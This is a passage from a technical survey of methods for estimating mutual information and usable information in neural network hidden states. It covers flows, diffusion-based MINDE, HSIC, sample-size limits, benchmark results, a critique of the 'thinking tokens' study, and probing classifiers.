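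Normalizing flows can avoid this problem. A flow is a neural network in which every step is reversible, so applying one flow to X and another to Y leaves their mutual information unchanged. Training adjusts the flows to bring the transformed data as close as possible to a joint Gaussian distribution, and the Gaussian formula then gives the estimate. In the earlier example with Y³, the flow would learn to take the cube root, which restores the correlation of 0.9 and gives the correct value of 0.83 nats.

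Batch size does not cap this estimate, because the method does not depend on picking a partner from a limited set. Ten canonical correlations of 0.99 give 19.6 nats, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure a correlation of 0.99 accurately. InfoNCE would need a batch of about 320 million pairs to reach the same value.

This method makes an assumption about how X and Y depend on each other. Suppose X is Gaussian and Y equals X or −X with equal probability. Both variables are already Gaussian, so a flow that makes each variable Gaussian doesn't need to change them. Their correlation is zero, so the formula gives zero mutual information, even though the size of X can be calculated exactly from Y. Foresti and colleagues cite a theorem that the error is at most the relative entropy between the true distribution and the fitted one, if the fitted model has the correct distributions for X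 and Y separately. More flexible models than a single Gaussian reduce this error but make the mutual information harder to calculate.

Flows also keep the same number of dimensions, so a flow for a 4,096-unit layer has to model all 4,096 units, even if only a few are related to Y. Abdelaleem and colleagues conclude that flows therefore need as much data as methods that work in the full space.

### MINDE

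*MINDE* (Franzese, Bounoua and Michiardi, 2023) bases its estimator on diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from data. At each noise level, it estimates the direction in which the probability of the noisy data increases fastest. Researchers call this direction the score function, which is unrelated to a critic's scores.

One version of MINDE works as follows:

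1. Add increasing amounts of noise to X.
2. Train a network to estimate the score function in two situations, once with access to the matching Y and once without.
3. At each noise level, calculate the average squared difference between the two estimates.
4. Add up these differences over all noise levels, with a weight that depends on how fast the noise grows.

If Y contains no information about X, knowing Y does not help remove the noise, so the two estimates agree and the total is zero.

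The calculation can be done by hand for two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ. If the added noise has variance t, the average squared difference is 1/(1 − ρ² + t) − 1/(1 + t). For ρ = 0.9, it is 4.26 with no noise, 0.34 at t = 1 and 0.007 at t = 10. Half the area under this curve is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), or 0.83 nats, which matches the Gaussian formula.

MINDE does not use shuffled pairs, so it has neither InfoNCE's ceiling nor the exponentially large averages of MINE and NWJ. Franzese and colleagues stress that the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and argue that theoretical limits on lower bounds therefore do not apply to it. Errors shared by the two score estimates cancel out, but other errors can make the estimate too high or too low, so a high estimate does not guarantee that the true mutual information is high.

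Training a diffusion model takes far more computation and data than training a critic. Abdelaleem and colleagues found MINDE unusable on their smaller recordings for this reason.

### Compressing the data first

Another approach is to compress X and Y into a few numbers each, then apply an estimator such as KSG to the compressed data. By the data processing inequality, the compressed versions share no more information than the originals. Franzese and colleagues show that nothing is lost if a decoder can restore the original data exactly, but in practice a hidden state can never be restored exactly from a short summary.

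Compressing each variable separately can discard the information the two share. Suppose X consists of two units. One has a standard deviation of 10 and is unrelated to Y, and the other has a standard deviation of 1. Y has the same structure. The two low-variance units have a correlation of 0.9, so X and Y share 0.83 nats of information.

An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it, keeps the information that most reduces its reconstruction error. If it can keep only one number, it keeps the large unit, because dropping it would add 100 to the squared error and dropping the small unit would add only 1. The compressed versions of X and Y are then independent, so even a perfect estimator of their mutual information would return zero.

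Abdelaleem and colleagues, who developed a competing method, say that latent mutual information (LMI) estimation compresses the variables separately, and that this approach has missed shared signals in some cases.

Their alternative is to compress both variables together. A separable critic already does this, because it turns x and y into short vectors and is trained to keep the information that helps match them. In the example, a critic with one number per variable would keep the small units. Abdelaleem and colleagues also add randomness to the short vectors and penalise the networks for keeping unnecessary detail, which makes it harder for the critic to memorise individual pairs.

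### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) tests whether two variables, X and Y, are related by checking whether inputs that are similar in X also tend to be similar in Y. It does not estimate their mutual information.

1. Choose a kernel, a function that measures similarity. A Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical values and approaches 0 as the distance grows.
2. Make a table of the similarities between all N samples in X, and another for Y.
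3. Centre each table by subtracting the row and column averages from every entry and adding back the overall average.
4. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables and average the products.

With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent, so it can detect any kind of dependence. In a finite sample, it is usually slightly above zero even for independent variables. An observer can allow for this by shuffling Y many times, recomputing HSIC after each shuffle, and checking whether the original value is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones.

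The size of HSIC depends on the kernel, so it cannot be read as a number of bits. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and Y is a copy of it, so they share 1 bit. If the kernel gives 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones, every entry of the centred kernel matrix is 0.5 or −0.5, and HSIC is 0.25. If a wider kernel gives 0.5 for different values, HSIC falls to 0.0625, although X and Y still share 1 bit.

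HSIC can also fall when the mutual information rises. With the first kernel, a variable with four equally likely values and its exact copy share 2 bits, but their HSIC is only 0.19. HSIC therefore cannot rank targets by how much information a layer contains about them.

HSIC needs no training, but each table has N² entries for N samples, or 100 million for 10,000 samples. Dividing the HSIC between two variables by the square root of the product of each variable's HSIC with itself gives centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that researchers often use to compare layers. The score for the coin toss and its copy is 1 with either kernel, but it generally depends on the kernel when the variables are not exact copies.

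## Why the estimates fail in high dimensions and how to check them

All of these estimators return a number even when the recording contains too little data to support it. The number can be wrong because the variables share too much information for the sample size, or because the shared information is spread over too many dimensions. The first problem has a proven limit. Most of the evidence for the second comes from tests on data whose mutual information is known.

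### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that the sample size limits how much mutual information anyone can guarantee. Their theorem covers every method that takes N independent pairs and returns a lower bound with two properties:

- The bound is distribution-free, meaning that it has to work for every possible distribution of pairs.
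- The bound has high confidence. For each distribution, it is no greater than the true mutual information in at least 99% of recordings.

With N ≥ 50 samples, any such bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats in at least 96% of recordings, however large the true mutual information is.

The limit exists because an observer cannot tell a large set of possible values from a much larger one. Suppose 10,000 recorded prompts are all different. They might come from 10¹⁰ equally likely prompts, which have an entropy of 23 nats, since 10,000 draws from that many include a repeat only about 0.5% of the time. They might also come from 10¹⁰⁰⁰ equally likely prompts, which have an entropy of 2,303 nats. The recordings look the same in both cases, so a method that avoids overestimating the entropy in the smaller case cannot guarantee more than 23 nats in the larger one.

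The general proof has four steps:

1. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either discrete variable, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy. Continuous variables reduce to this case, because binning them finely enough gets as close as desired to their mutual information.
2. Take any distribution with a very large number of values. Keep the kN² most likely values, and replace all the others with kN² values that share the remaining probability equally. The altered distribution has 2kN² values, so its entropy is at most ln(2kN²).
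3. N samples form about N²/2 pairs, and the chance that a given pair consists of the same rare value twice is at most 1/(kN²). Under both distributions, a repeat among the rare values therefore has a probability of at most about 1/(2k). Without such a repeat, the two distributions produce the same patterns of counts.
4. The method has to be right about the altered distribution, so it nearly always returns at most ln(2kN²). It cannot tell the two distributions apart, so it nearly always does the same for the original. Setting k = 34 gives about 2 ln N + 4.2, which the theorem rounds up.

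For a million samples, the limit is 2 ln 1,000,000 + 5 = 32.6 nats, or 47 bits. If each token adds 3 bits of uncertainty on average, a 1,000-token prompt has an entropy of 3,000 bits. Guaranteeing that a layer keeps all 3,000 bits would take about 10⁴⁵⁰ samples.

The rare shuffled pairs that bias MINE impose a similar limit on the Donsker-Varadhan bound. Suppose a critic scores 10,000 matched pairs 20 and 10,000 shuffled pairs 0, so the estimated bound is 20 nats. If one in 10,000 of all possible shuffled pairs would score 20, the true bound is only 9.2 nats, or ln 10,000. A sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs would contain none of these more than a third of the time. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in Belghazi and colleagues' proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. The corrected number grows exponentially with the range of the critic's scores.

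### What escapes the limit

The limit rarely matters for simple targets. For example, ten equally likely topics have an entropy of 3.3 bits, well below the limit for any reasonable recording. The limit matters when an observer wants to know how much of a whole input a hidden state retains.

Extra assumptions can remove the limit. If the observer knows that the variables are jointly Gaussian, a few thousand samples can establish that the mutual information is large. Knowing the network also helps. If a deterministic network gives every prompt a different hidden state, the mutual information equals the entropy of the prompts. An observer who drew the prompts from a known distribution can calculate that entropy. The observer can confirm that no information was lost by recovering the exact input from the hidden state.

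An estimate with no guarantee can also exceed the limit. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracting the second model's average loss from the first's. Each average loss is an easily measured upper bound on an entropy, but their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information.

They tested this on 128-dimensional Gaussian data with a true value of 106.3 nats, using batches of 128 samples. Their method returned 104.2 nats, compared with 34.6 for MINE and 4.85 for InfoNCE, which had reached its ceiling of ln 128. They used the true value to tune every method, so these are best-case results. On real text, the method returned 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. For shuffled pairs, whose true value is zero, it returned −2.4 and −2.6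 bits.

McAllester and Stratos argue that we should not expect a guaranteed large lower bound on the entropy of text, because it would prove that no future model, however intelligent, could predict text much better than current models do.

### The July 2026 benchmark

Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators on data with known mutual information, which they built in two ways:

- **Synthetic data.** They started from distributions with an exact formula and applied reversible transformations, which make the data more complicated without changing the mutual information.
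- **Real images.** They drew a pair of related labels or brightness levels and then chose an image to match each one. Two different pictures of the same handwritten digit, for example, share only the identity of the digit, which is ln 10 = 2.3 nats.

The estimators were KSG and WKL, which both use nearest neighbours, the critic-based MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE, and two versions of MINDE. For the critics, the researchers measured the average error in nats at different sample sizes. These results are for one-dimensional variables and critics with 64 hidden units:

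| Samples | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.92 | 2.68 | 3.07 |
| 500 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 1.58 | 1.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.36 | 1.54 | 1.07 |

Increasing the data from 1,000 to 10,000 samples barely helped. The critics estimated mutual information well when the true value was low but could not reach high values, even when each variable had only one dimension.

In one to three dimensions, the nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than the critics, especially at high mutual information, and used less time and memory. They did not finish within the time limit on raw images, so the benchmark has no accuracy figures for them on that data. InfoNCE also ran out of time on the images, because its joint critic had to score every combination of images in a batch.

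The methods that did finish on raw digit images made large errors. When the pairs shared 2.3 nats, MINE was off by 0.40 nats, the better version of MINDE by 0.51 and NWJ by 1.36. When the pairs shared 5 nats through their brightness, the errors were 2.30, 0.93 and 3.49 nats, in the same order.

The task became much easier when Foresti and colleagues first used an image network to compress each photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset to 16 numbers. KSG's error was then at most 0.01 nats, and the critics' errors were at most 0.03 nats. WKL still failed, with an error equal to the true value every time, as if it had returned zero. With 512 numbers per photograph, the critics' errors were at most 0.05 nats, but KSG did not finish in the time allowed and MINDE became numerically unstable. Compression works this well only if it preserves the information the two variables share, which here was the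 class of the photograph.

MINDE did best when the true value was very high, but its accuracy depended on how the data were distributed. In 64 dimensions with a true value of 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats from Gaussian data. After a reversible transformation that gave each unit a uniform distribution, it estimated about 50.

Foresti and colleagues conclude that no method wins everywhere. They also describe two difficulties that affect many kinds of estimator:

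- **Numerical precision.** Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 6.56 nats. Lowering the correlation by another millionth removes 0.35 nats, and standard 32-bit arithmetic can barely represent the difference.
- **Rare events.** Suppose 99% of texts put a network in one default state, each of the rest puts it in one of a million other states, and Y identifies the state. The mutual information is 0.19 nats, nearly all of it from the rare texts. A sample of 100 texts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and the average is then 0.01 nats even if the observer knows every probability ratio exactly. Two rare texts would give 0.38 nats.

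### When a few dimensions carry the information

Abdelaleem and colleagues show that estimation can work on wide data if the two variables depend on each other through only a few underlying dimensions, called latent dimensions. They generated ten pairs of correlated Gaussian variables that shared 4 bits in total. Two fixed random networks then expanded each side to 500 numbers. They ran several methods on the result:

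| Method | 256 samples | 16,384 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Abdelaleem and colleagues | 4.1 ± 0.2 bits | 3.7 ± 0.1 bits |
| LMI | 0.65 bits | 1.6 bits |
| MINDE | Failed | 131 or 412 bits, depending on the version |

KSG returned between 1 and 2.8 bits. The result from 256 samples is remarkable because there were fewer samples than dimensions. But the larger sample gave a worse estimate with a smaller error bar, and that estimate was three error bars from the true value.

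The method stopped working as the researchers spread the same 4 bits of information over more latent dimensions. With ten latent dimensions, each pair of variables has a correlation of about 0.65. With 100, the correlation is 0.23, and the method recovered only part of the information from about 100,000 samples. With 500, it is 0.11, and no sample size they tried gave a reliable estimate. Their analysis of the Gaussian case suggests that the number of samples needed to detect any information grows with the square of the number of latent dimensions, so ten times as many dimensions would require about 100 times as many samples.

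The image tests fit this pattern. One test paired a rotated, rescaled digit with a different picture of the same digit with added noise. The true value was 3.32 bits, and the method estimated 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 pairs. With fewer than about 4,000 pairs, it underestimated the true value.

Colour photographs were harder. When the researchers trained the whole critic from scratch, the estimates were still rising at about 100,000 samples. When they used a pretrained image network, the estimates levelled off quickly, at about 3 bits for ten classes and 4 bits for 100. The maximum for 100 classes is 6.64 bits, but many of the classes look alike, so the true value is unknown.

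For a language model, the number of latent dimensions depends on the target. Whether a text is in French may involve only a few directions in a 4,096-unit layer, while the exact wording of a prompt involves many more. A good result for a text's language therefore doesn't show that an estimate for its wording is reliable.

### A protocol for checking an estimate

Abdelaleem and colleagues propose a series of checks that an observer can apply to any critic-based estimator:

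1. **Choose an estimator.** Start with InfoNCE. If the result is close to the logarithm of the batch size, increase the batch or switch to SMILE. If InfoNCE and SMILE disagree, use SMILE with the randomised critic described in the previous section.
2. **Stop training early.** Hold back some pairs and calculate the estimate on them after each pass through the training data. This held-out estimate rises at first and then falls as the critic starts to memorise. Find the pass where it peaks, and report the estimate on the training data from that pass.
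3. **Split the data.** Repeat the estimate on the full dataset, on two halves, on three thirds, and so on up to ten tenths.
4. **Increase the critic's output size.** Start with one number per variable and add more until the estimate stops rising. In the 500-dimensional test, 32 numbers were enough.
5. **Extrapolate.** Plot the average estimate against the number of parts. If the error is proportional to one over the sample size, the points lie on a straight line, and extending the line to zero parts gives the value for unlimited data. Averages of 3.6 bits for the full dataset, 3.4 for halves and 3.2 for thirds would extrapolate to 3.8 bits.
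6. **Test the line.** Fit a curve with a squared term. If the squared term's coefficient is more than a tenth of the linear one, drop the smallest parts and try again. If only five or fewer divisions remain, report that the estimate is unreliable.
7. **Report an interval.** The scatter around the line gives a range for the extrapolated value.

Reporting the training estimate in step 2 goes against normal practice in machine learning. The researchers argue that the held-out estimate is too low on average, and their tests support this. But because the final figure comes from training data, it is not a lower bound, even if the estimator would give one on fresh data.

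The checks can miss serious errors. In one benchmark task, two three-dimensional variables had a spiral structure and shared 1.02 nats of information. A critic with 16 units per hidden layer gave 0.69 ± 0.04 nats, although its published diagnostics were within the limits. A critic with 256 units per hidden layer gave 0.99 ± 0.05 nats. An observer should therefore try a larger critic even when the line is straight.

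Another estimator, GAN-DIME, passed the curvature test on 256 samples of the 500-dimensional data but extrapolated to 1.14 ± 0.15 bits instead of the correct 4. The points for the smallest parts of the data were all below the fitted line, so Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend checking for such patterns too. The interval covers only the scatter of the estimates, not information missed because the critic cannot represent it or because it is too fine-grained for the sample size.

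When the recordings come from a language model, the observer should also keep each document within one part, as with training and test sets, so that smaller parts contain less independent data. The observer should run the whole procedure on shuffled pairs as well, and confirm that the result is close to zero.

### Testing the "thinking tokens" result

A study of reasoning models shows why these checks matter. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that a model's hidden states contain sudden peaks of information about the correct answer at words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "So", which they called "thinking tokens".

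They used 100 competition mathematics problems and models including QwQ-32B and several versions of DeepSeek-R1, and proceeded as follows:

1. Let the model solve a problem, and record the last layer's hidden state at each generated token, for about 500 tokens.
2. Run the reference answer through the same model and record its hidden state. The conference version of *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* specifies that this answer includes the worked reasoning as well as the final solution.
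3. Calculate HSIC between the two hidden states for each token, and treat it as an estimate of mutual information.
4. Call a value a peak if it exceeds the upper quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles.

Between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens were peaks, depending on the model. Preventing the models from writing thinking tokens substantially reduced their scores on mathematics tests, while blocking the same number of other tokens, chosen at random, had little effect.

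The peaks are HSIC values, so they are not in bits. The published values also do not match the published formula. With a Gaussian kernel, the formula's result cannot exceed n²/(4(n − 1)²) for n samples. This limit is 1 for two samples and approaches 0.25 as n grows. Qian and colleagues report averages of 3.30, 3.35 and 4.04 for three of the models, so they must have calculated something different from the formula.

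It is also unclear what the samples were. Mutual information and HSIC measure how two variables vary together across many samples, but each token of each solution provides only one hidden state to compare with one answer, and with n = 1 the formula gives 0/0.

In a follow-up study, *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning*, Yauw, Kou and Yang (2026) used the same HSIC implementation with 512 of the numbers in each last-layer hidden state. This suggests that the individual units served as the samples. If so, a peak means that units with similar activations at that token also have similar activations for the answer. Any two hidden states from the same model may resemble each other in this way. If the peaks stayed in the same places when each solution was compared with the answer to a different problem, they would not reflect information about the correct answer.

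The rule for identifying peaks finds some in almost any data. It would flag about 0.35% of values drawn from a normal distribution, or 1.8 tokens out of 508. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 2.6 peaks in 508 tokens, which is not much higher. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 24.5 peaks in 511 tokens, far more than a normal distribution would produce.

Yauw and colleagues adjusted the kernel width for each type of model, because a badly chosen width makes all hidden states look equally similar. They found that the peaks vary greatly between models. The Llama version had peaks in at least 87% of problems in each of the four subjects tested. The small Qwen version had them in 63% of mathematics problems, 1.5% of common-sense questions and no logic problems. Its answers were limited to 512 tokens, compared with 4,096 for the Llama version, which may explain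 part of the difference.

Qian and colleagues also prove that more mutual information between the whole sequence of hidden states and the answer tightens limits on the model's error rate. Their proof concerns true mutual information across problems, and each hidden state counts only for the information it adds to the earlier ones. If the first hidden state is different for every problem, it determines the reference answer, so the hidden states at later tokens, including "Wait", add no information about that answer.

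The blocking experiment is better evidence that the words matter, because it changes what the model does. But "So", "Let" and "I" are common in mathematical reasoning, while most randomly chosen tokens would hardly ever appear in it. Blocking the comparison tokens would probably do little unless they were equally common. The experiment also removes words from the output, not information from the hidden states. With "Wait" blocked, the model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead.

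An observer could test the original claim by recording the hidden state at "Wait" in thousands of different problems and choosing a target with few possible values, such as whether the final answer will be correct. That target has at most 1 bit of entropy, so the sample-size limit would not affect the estimate. The observer could then compare the result with the same measurement at ordinary words.

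## Probing classifiers as measures of usable information

When a target has only a few possible values, such as whether an answer is correct, the observer can train a probe instead of a general mutual information estimator. The probe's errors give a lower bound on how much information the hidden state contains about the target. They also indicate how much of that information that kind of probe can extract.

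### Training and scoring a probe

Suppose an observer has recorded one hidden state of 4,096 units for each of 20,000 texts, and each text has one of four equally common topics. The observer trains a linear probe as follows:

1. Split the texts into training, validation and test sets, keeping each document in one set.
2. Multiply the hidden state by a table of weights and add a constant for each topic. This gives four scores. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. The probe has 4 × 4,097 = 16,388 adjustable numbers.
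3. Adjust those numbers to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log₂ q(y | h) over the training texts. Here q(y | h) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct topic y after reading hidden state h. A probability of ½ costs 1 bit, and a probability of ¼ costs 2 bits.
4. Repeat with other settings, such as a different layer or a penalty on large weights, and keep the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the validation set.
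5. Calculate that probe's cross-entropy on the test set, once.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained 50 probes with randomly chosen settings for each estimate in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* and selected among them in this way.

### The cross-entropy bound

The test cross-entropy gives a bound on mutual information. Let p(y | h) be the true probability of topic y given hidden state h.

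1. Split the probe's loss into two parts: −log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂ (p/q).
2. Average both parts over all texts. The first becomes the conditional entropy H(Y|h). The second becomes the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the probe's probabilities, which is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y|h).
3. Mutual information is H(Y) − H(Y|h), so I(h; Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

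Four equally common topics have an entropy of 2 bits. If a linear probe predicts the topic from a hidden state with a cross-entropy of 1.1 bits, the hidden state contains at least 0.9 bits of information about the topic. If a larger probe lowers the cross-entropy to 0.7 bits, the same hidden state contains at least 1.3 bits. The extra 0.4 bits were already in the hidden state, but the linear probe could not read them.

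Accuracy gives a bound too, through Fano's inequality. For K classes and an error rate e,

H(Y|h) ≤ −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) + e log₂ (K − 1)

The first two terms are the uncertainty about whether the probe is right. The last is the uncertainty about which of the other classes is correct when the probe is wrong. With four classes and 90% accuracy, the terms add up to 0.47 + 0.16 = 0.63 bits. The hidden state therefore contains at least 2 − 0.63 = 1.37 bits about the class.

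The two bounds can differ for the same probe. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.9999. Each error has a log loss of about 15 bits, so the cross-entropy is 1.49 bits and the cross-entropy bound is only 0.51 bits. Lowering the stated probability to 0.9 reduces the cross-entropy to 0.63 bits and raises the bound to 1.37 bits. An observer can make this correction using the validation set.

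### When the estimate is not a strict bound

The inequality applies to the probe's average loss over all the texts it might be given. A test set gives only an estimate of that average, and an unlucky sample can push the resulting information estimate above the true mutual information. An observer can correct for this if the probe's loss has a maximum. If the probe never assigns a probability below 0.001, its loss on any text is at most about 10 bits. With 10,000 independent test texts, Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees with 99% confidence that the true cross-entropy is at most 0.15 bits above the measured one. Subtracting 0.15 bits from the information estimate therefore gives a lower bound at the same confidence level.

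Scoring the probe on its training texts breaks the bound more seriously, because the probe may have memorised them. Trying many probes on the test set and reporting the best does the same.

The estimate also requires the correct entropy for the target. Suppose the observer assumes four balanced topics, which gives an entropy of 2 bits, but one topic accounts for 70% of the texts and the others for 10% each. The actual entropy is 1.36 bits. A probe that ignored the hidden state and always predicted these frequencies as its probabilities would appear to have found 0.64 bits of information.

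The difference between two probes' estimates is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference in information. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's hidden states with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. A hidden state that identifies the word cannot contain less information about its part of speech than the word itself does. Yet the estimated gain from BERT was zero or negative in six of 11 languages, with a low of −0.13 bits in Turkish. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the relationship between hidden states and parts of speech from limited data, which left a larger error in the BERT estimate than in the fastText one.

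### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, treat the probe's limits as part of the definition. The observer first states a class V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information from X to Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss that one can achieve without seeing X. V must allow predictors to ignore X, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. For softmax probes with a bias term for each class, H_V(Y) is the ordinary entropy of Y, and usable information cannot exceed mutual information.

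Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, as in the toy network from the first section. On the raw inputs, the best linear softmax probe gives each answer a probability of ½. Its loss is 1 bit, so the usable information is zero. On the hidden state, a linear probe can separate the two answers completely, so the usable information is 1 bit.

The same example shows how precisely the observer has to specify the class of predictors. If a predictor used a line to classify three of the four raw inputs correctly, and always assigned 75% probability to its answer, its loss would be 0.81 bits and the usable information would be 0.19 bits. With the softmax probe, the usable information is zero, because the probe's confidence has to vary smoothly with distance from the line.

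The increase from one layer to the next is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits only mutual information, and mutual information stays at 1 bit. Xu and colleagues compare the increase to decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the code can use only the plain text. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example closer to neural networks. Replacing each sentence with a unique serial number preserves all the mutual information, but no one would expect a simple probe to predict grammar from serial numbers.

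Restricting the class also makes estimation possible in wide layers. Estimating mutual information requires accounting for every possible decoder, including those no one could find from the recording, while estimating usable information only requires finding the best member of V. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that depends on the flexibility of V and the number of samples. For linear prediction of a numerical target, the bound does not depend on the number of units, provided that the hidden states and weights have limited length. If the hidden states, weights and targets all have a length of at most 1, the error with a million samples is at most 0.04 nats with 98% confidence, whether the layer has 40 units or 4,096. With 10,000 samples, the limit rises to 0.38 nats. The actual error is often smaller, but guarantees of this kind are much weaker for large neural probes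 because those probes are so flexible.

### A score for observability

Dividing usable information by the target's entropy gives the repaired version of Baladi's index suggested earlier:

observability score = 1 − (cross-entropy of the best probe in V) / H(Y)

In the four-topic example, the score is 0.45 for linear probes and 0.65 for the larger ones. A score of 0 means no probe in the class does better than guessing from the topic frequencies, and 1 means the best probe removes all the uncertainty. Unlike Baladi's original version, the score uses no bins. Unless training penalises large weights, doubling every activation does not change the score, because a probe can compensate by halving its weights.

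For numerical targets, R² plays the same role. It is the share of a target's variance that a linear prediction explains, and Xu and colleagues show that it equals a special case of usable information divided by the target's variance.

The score holds only for the stated target, class of probes and population of texts, and for one layer and token position. It has other limits too:

- A score for one target says nothing about others, and scores cannot be added up. "The text is in French" and "the text contains accents" overlap, so adding them would count the same information twice.
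- Errors in the labels lower the maximum. If a random 10% of balanced yes-or-no labels are wrong, even a perfect observer can score only 0.53.
- A measured score is a low estimate of the class's true score if training did not find the best probe.
- The score does not test whether the network uses the information.

A high probe score also does not show that the network computed the target, because the target may be obvious from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares the probe's score with two reference points. The floor is how well a simple description of the input predicts the target, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. Garg reports the share of the gap between them that the probe recovers, (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

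Garg applied this to four well-known studies, setting the ceiling to 1 where it could not be estimated. One study had found that Llama-2's hidden states predict the coordinates of places. For places around the world, counts of short letter sequences in the place names gave an R² of 0.61, and the probes recovered 63% to 77% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. For locations within New York City, the same counts gave an R² of 0.33. The probes scored 0.22 on the smallest model and 0.36 on the largest, so they provide no evidence of an internal map of the city.

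Another study trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's hidden states, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. A classifier given only words and phrases from the conversations reached 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probes would almost certainly have been accurate whatever the model represents internally.

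### The dispute over probe size

A larger probe usually gets a higher score, and researchers disagree about whether it should. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, argue that a large probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden state encodes. To detect this, they built control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word the same random tag everywhere it occurs. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

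They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not help, and selectivity with it was 4.1. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have given higher accuracy only because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

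Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that an observer who wants to estimate mutual information should use the strongest probe available, because the probe with the lowest held-out loss gives the tightest bound. They also object to control tasks, because the best possible solution to one is a lookup table that stores each training word's random tag. Selectivity therefore favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language.

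Pimentel and colleagues argue that BERT's hidden states for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, because different sentences almost certainly produce different hidden states. This undermines their own aim, since a perfect probe would measure a fact about language and reveal nothing about BERT. They conclude that researchers should instead define how easy information is to extract.

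Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction. By the derivation above, cross-entropy equals H(Y) − I(h; Y) plus the probe's relative entropy, so a lower loss can come from a hidden state with more information or from a probe that fits better. They also compared selectivity with Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which randomises the hidden states instead of the labels, and found that the two have nearly the same theoretical error. Across more than 10,000 probe settings in three languages, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.09 to 0.16. Zhu and Rudzicz count this as close agreement because it matches the correlation between accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same criterion. But all these correlations are weak in absolute terms, so the choice of criterion can change which probe an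 observer selects.

A later objection to control tasks is that accuracy on random tags need not come from the probe alone, since it also depends on how easy the model makes it for a probe to recognise each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model, and it reached 74.48% on random tags. It was the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, but the paper's other tests ranked it best.

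*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) points out that a small probe can memorise only a limited amount, because N random yes-or-no labels contain N bits and a probe cannot store more bits than its adjustable numbers hold. A linear probe with 4,097 numbers of 16 bits each holds about 65,600 bits. On a million random labels, it can reach at most about 65% accuracy, even on the training data. A much higher accuracy means the labels follow some pattern. The paper attributes the pattern to knowledge in the model's parameters, but it may equally lie in the input text, as in Garg's examples. The limit is much weaker for labels that repeat, such as Hewitt and Liang's random tags, because the probe has to store only one tag per word.

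In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose to settle the size of the probe by giving it the same form as the network component being studied. The probe then measures how much information that component could extract from its input. They built a probe in the form of an attention head, the part of a transformer that compares token positions, and trained it to predict each sentence's syntax tree. They estimated that English sentences contain an average of 31.2 bits of information about their trees. The probe extracted up to 28.0 bits, or 90% of this information, from BERT. It extracted 82% from the related model RoBERTa and 89% from ALBERT, another related model. A more restricted probe of the kind used in earlier studies extracted only about 23 bits at best.

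BERT's actual attention heads did not compute anything closely resembling syntax trees. The principle therefore identifies what a component could extract, but not whether it does. Applying it also requires knowing the network's architecture, though not its weights.

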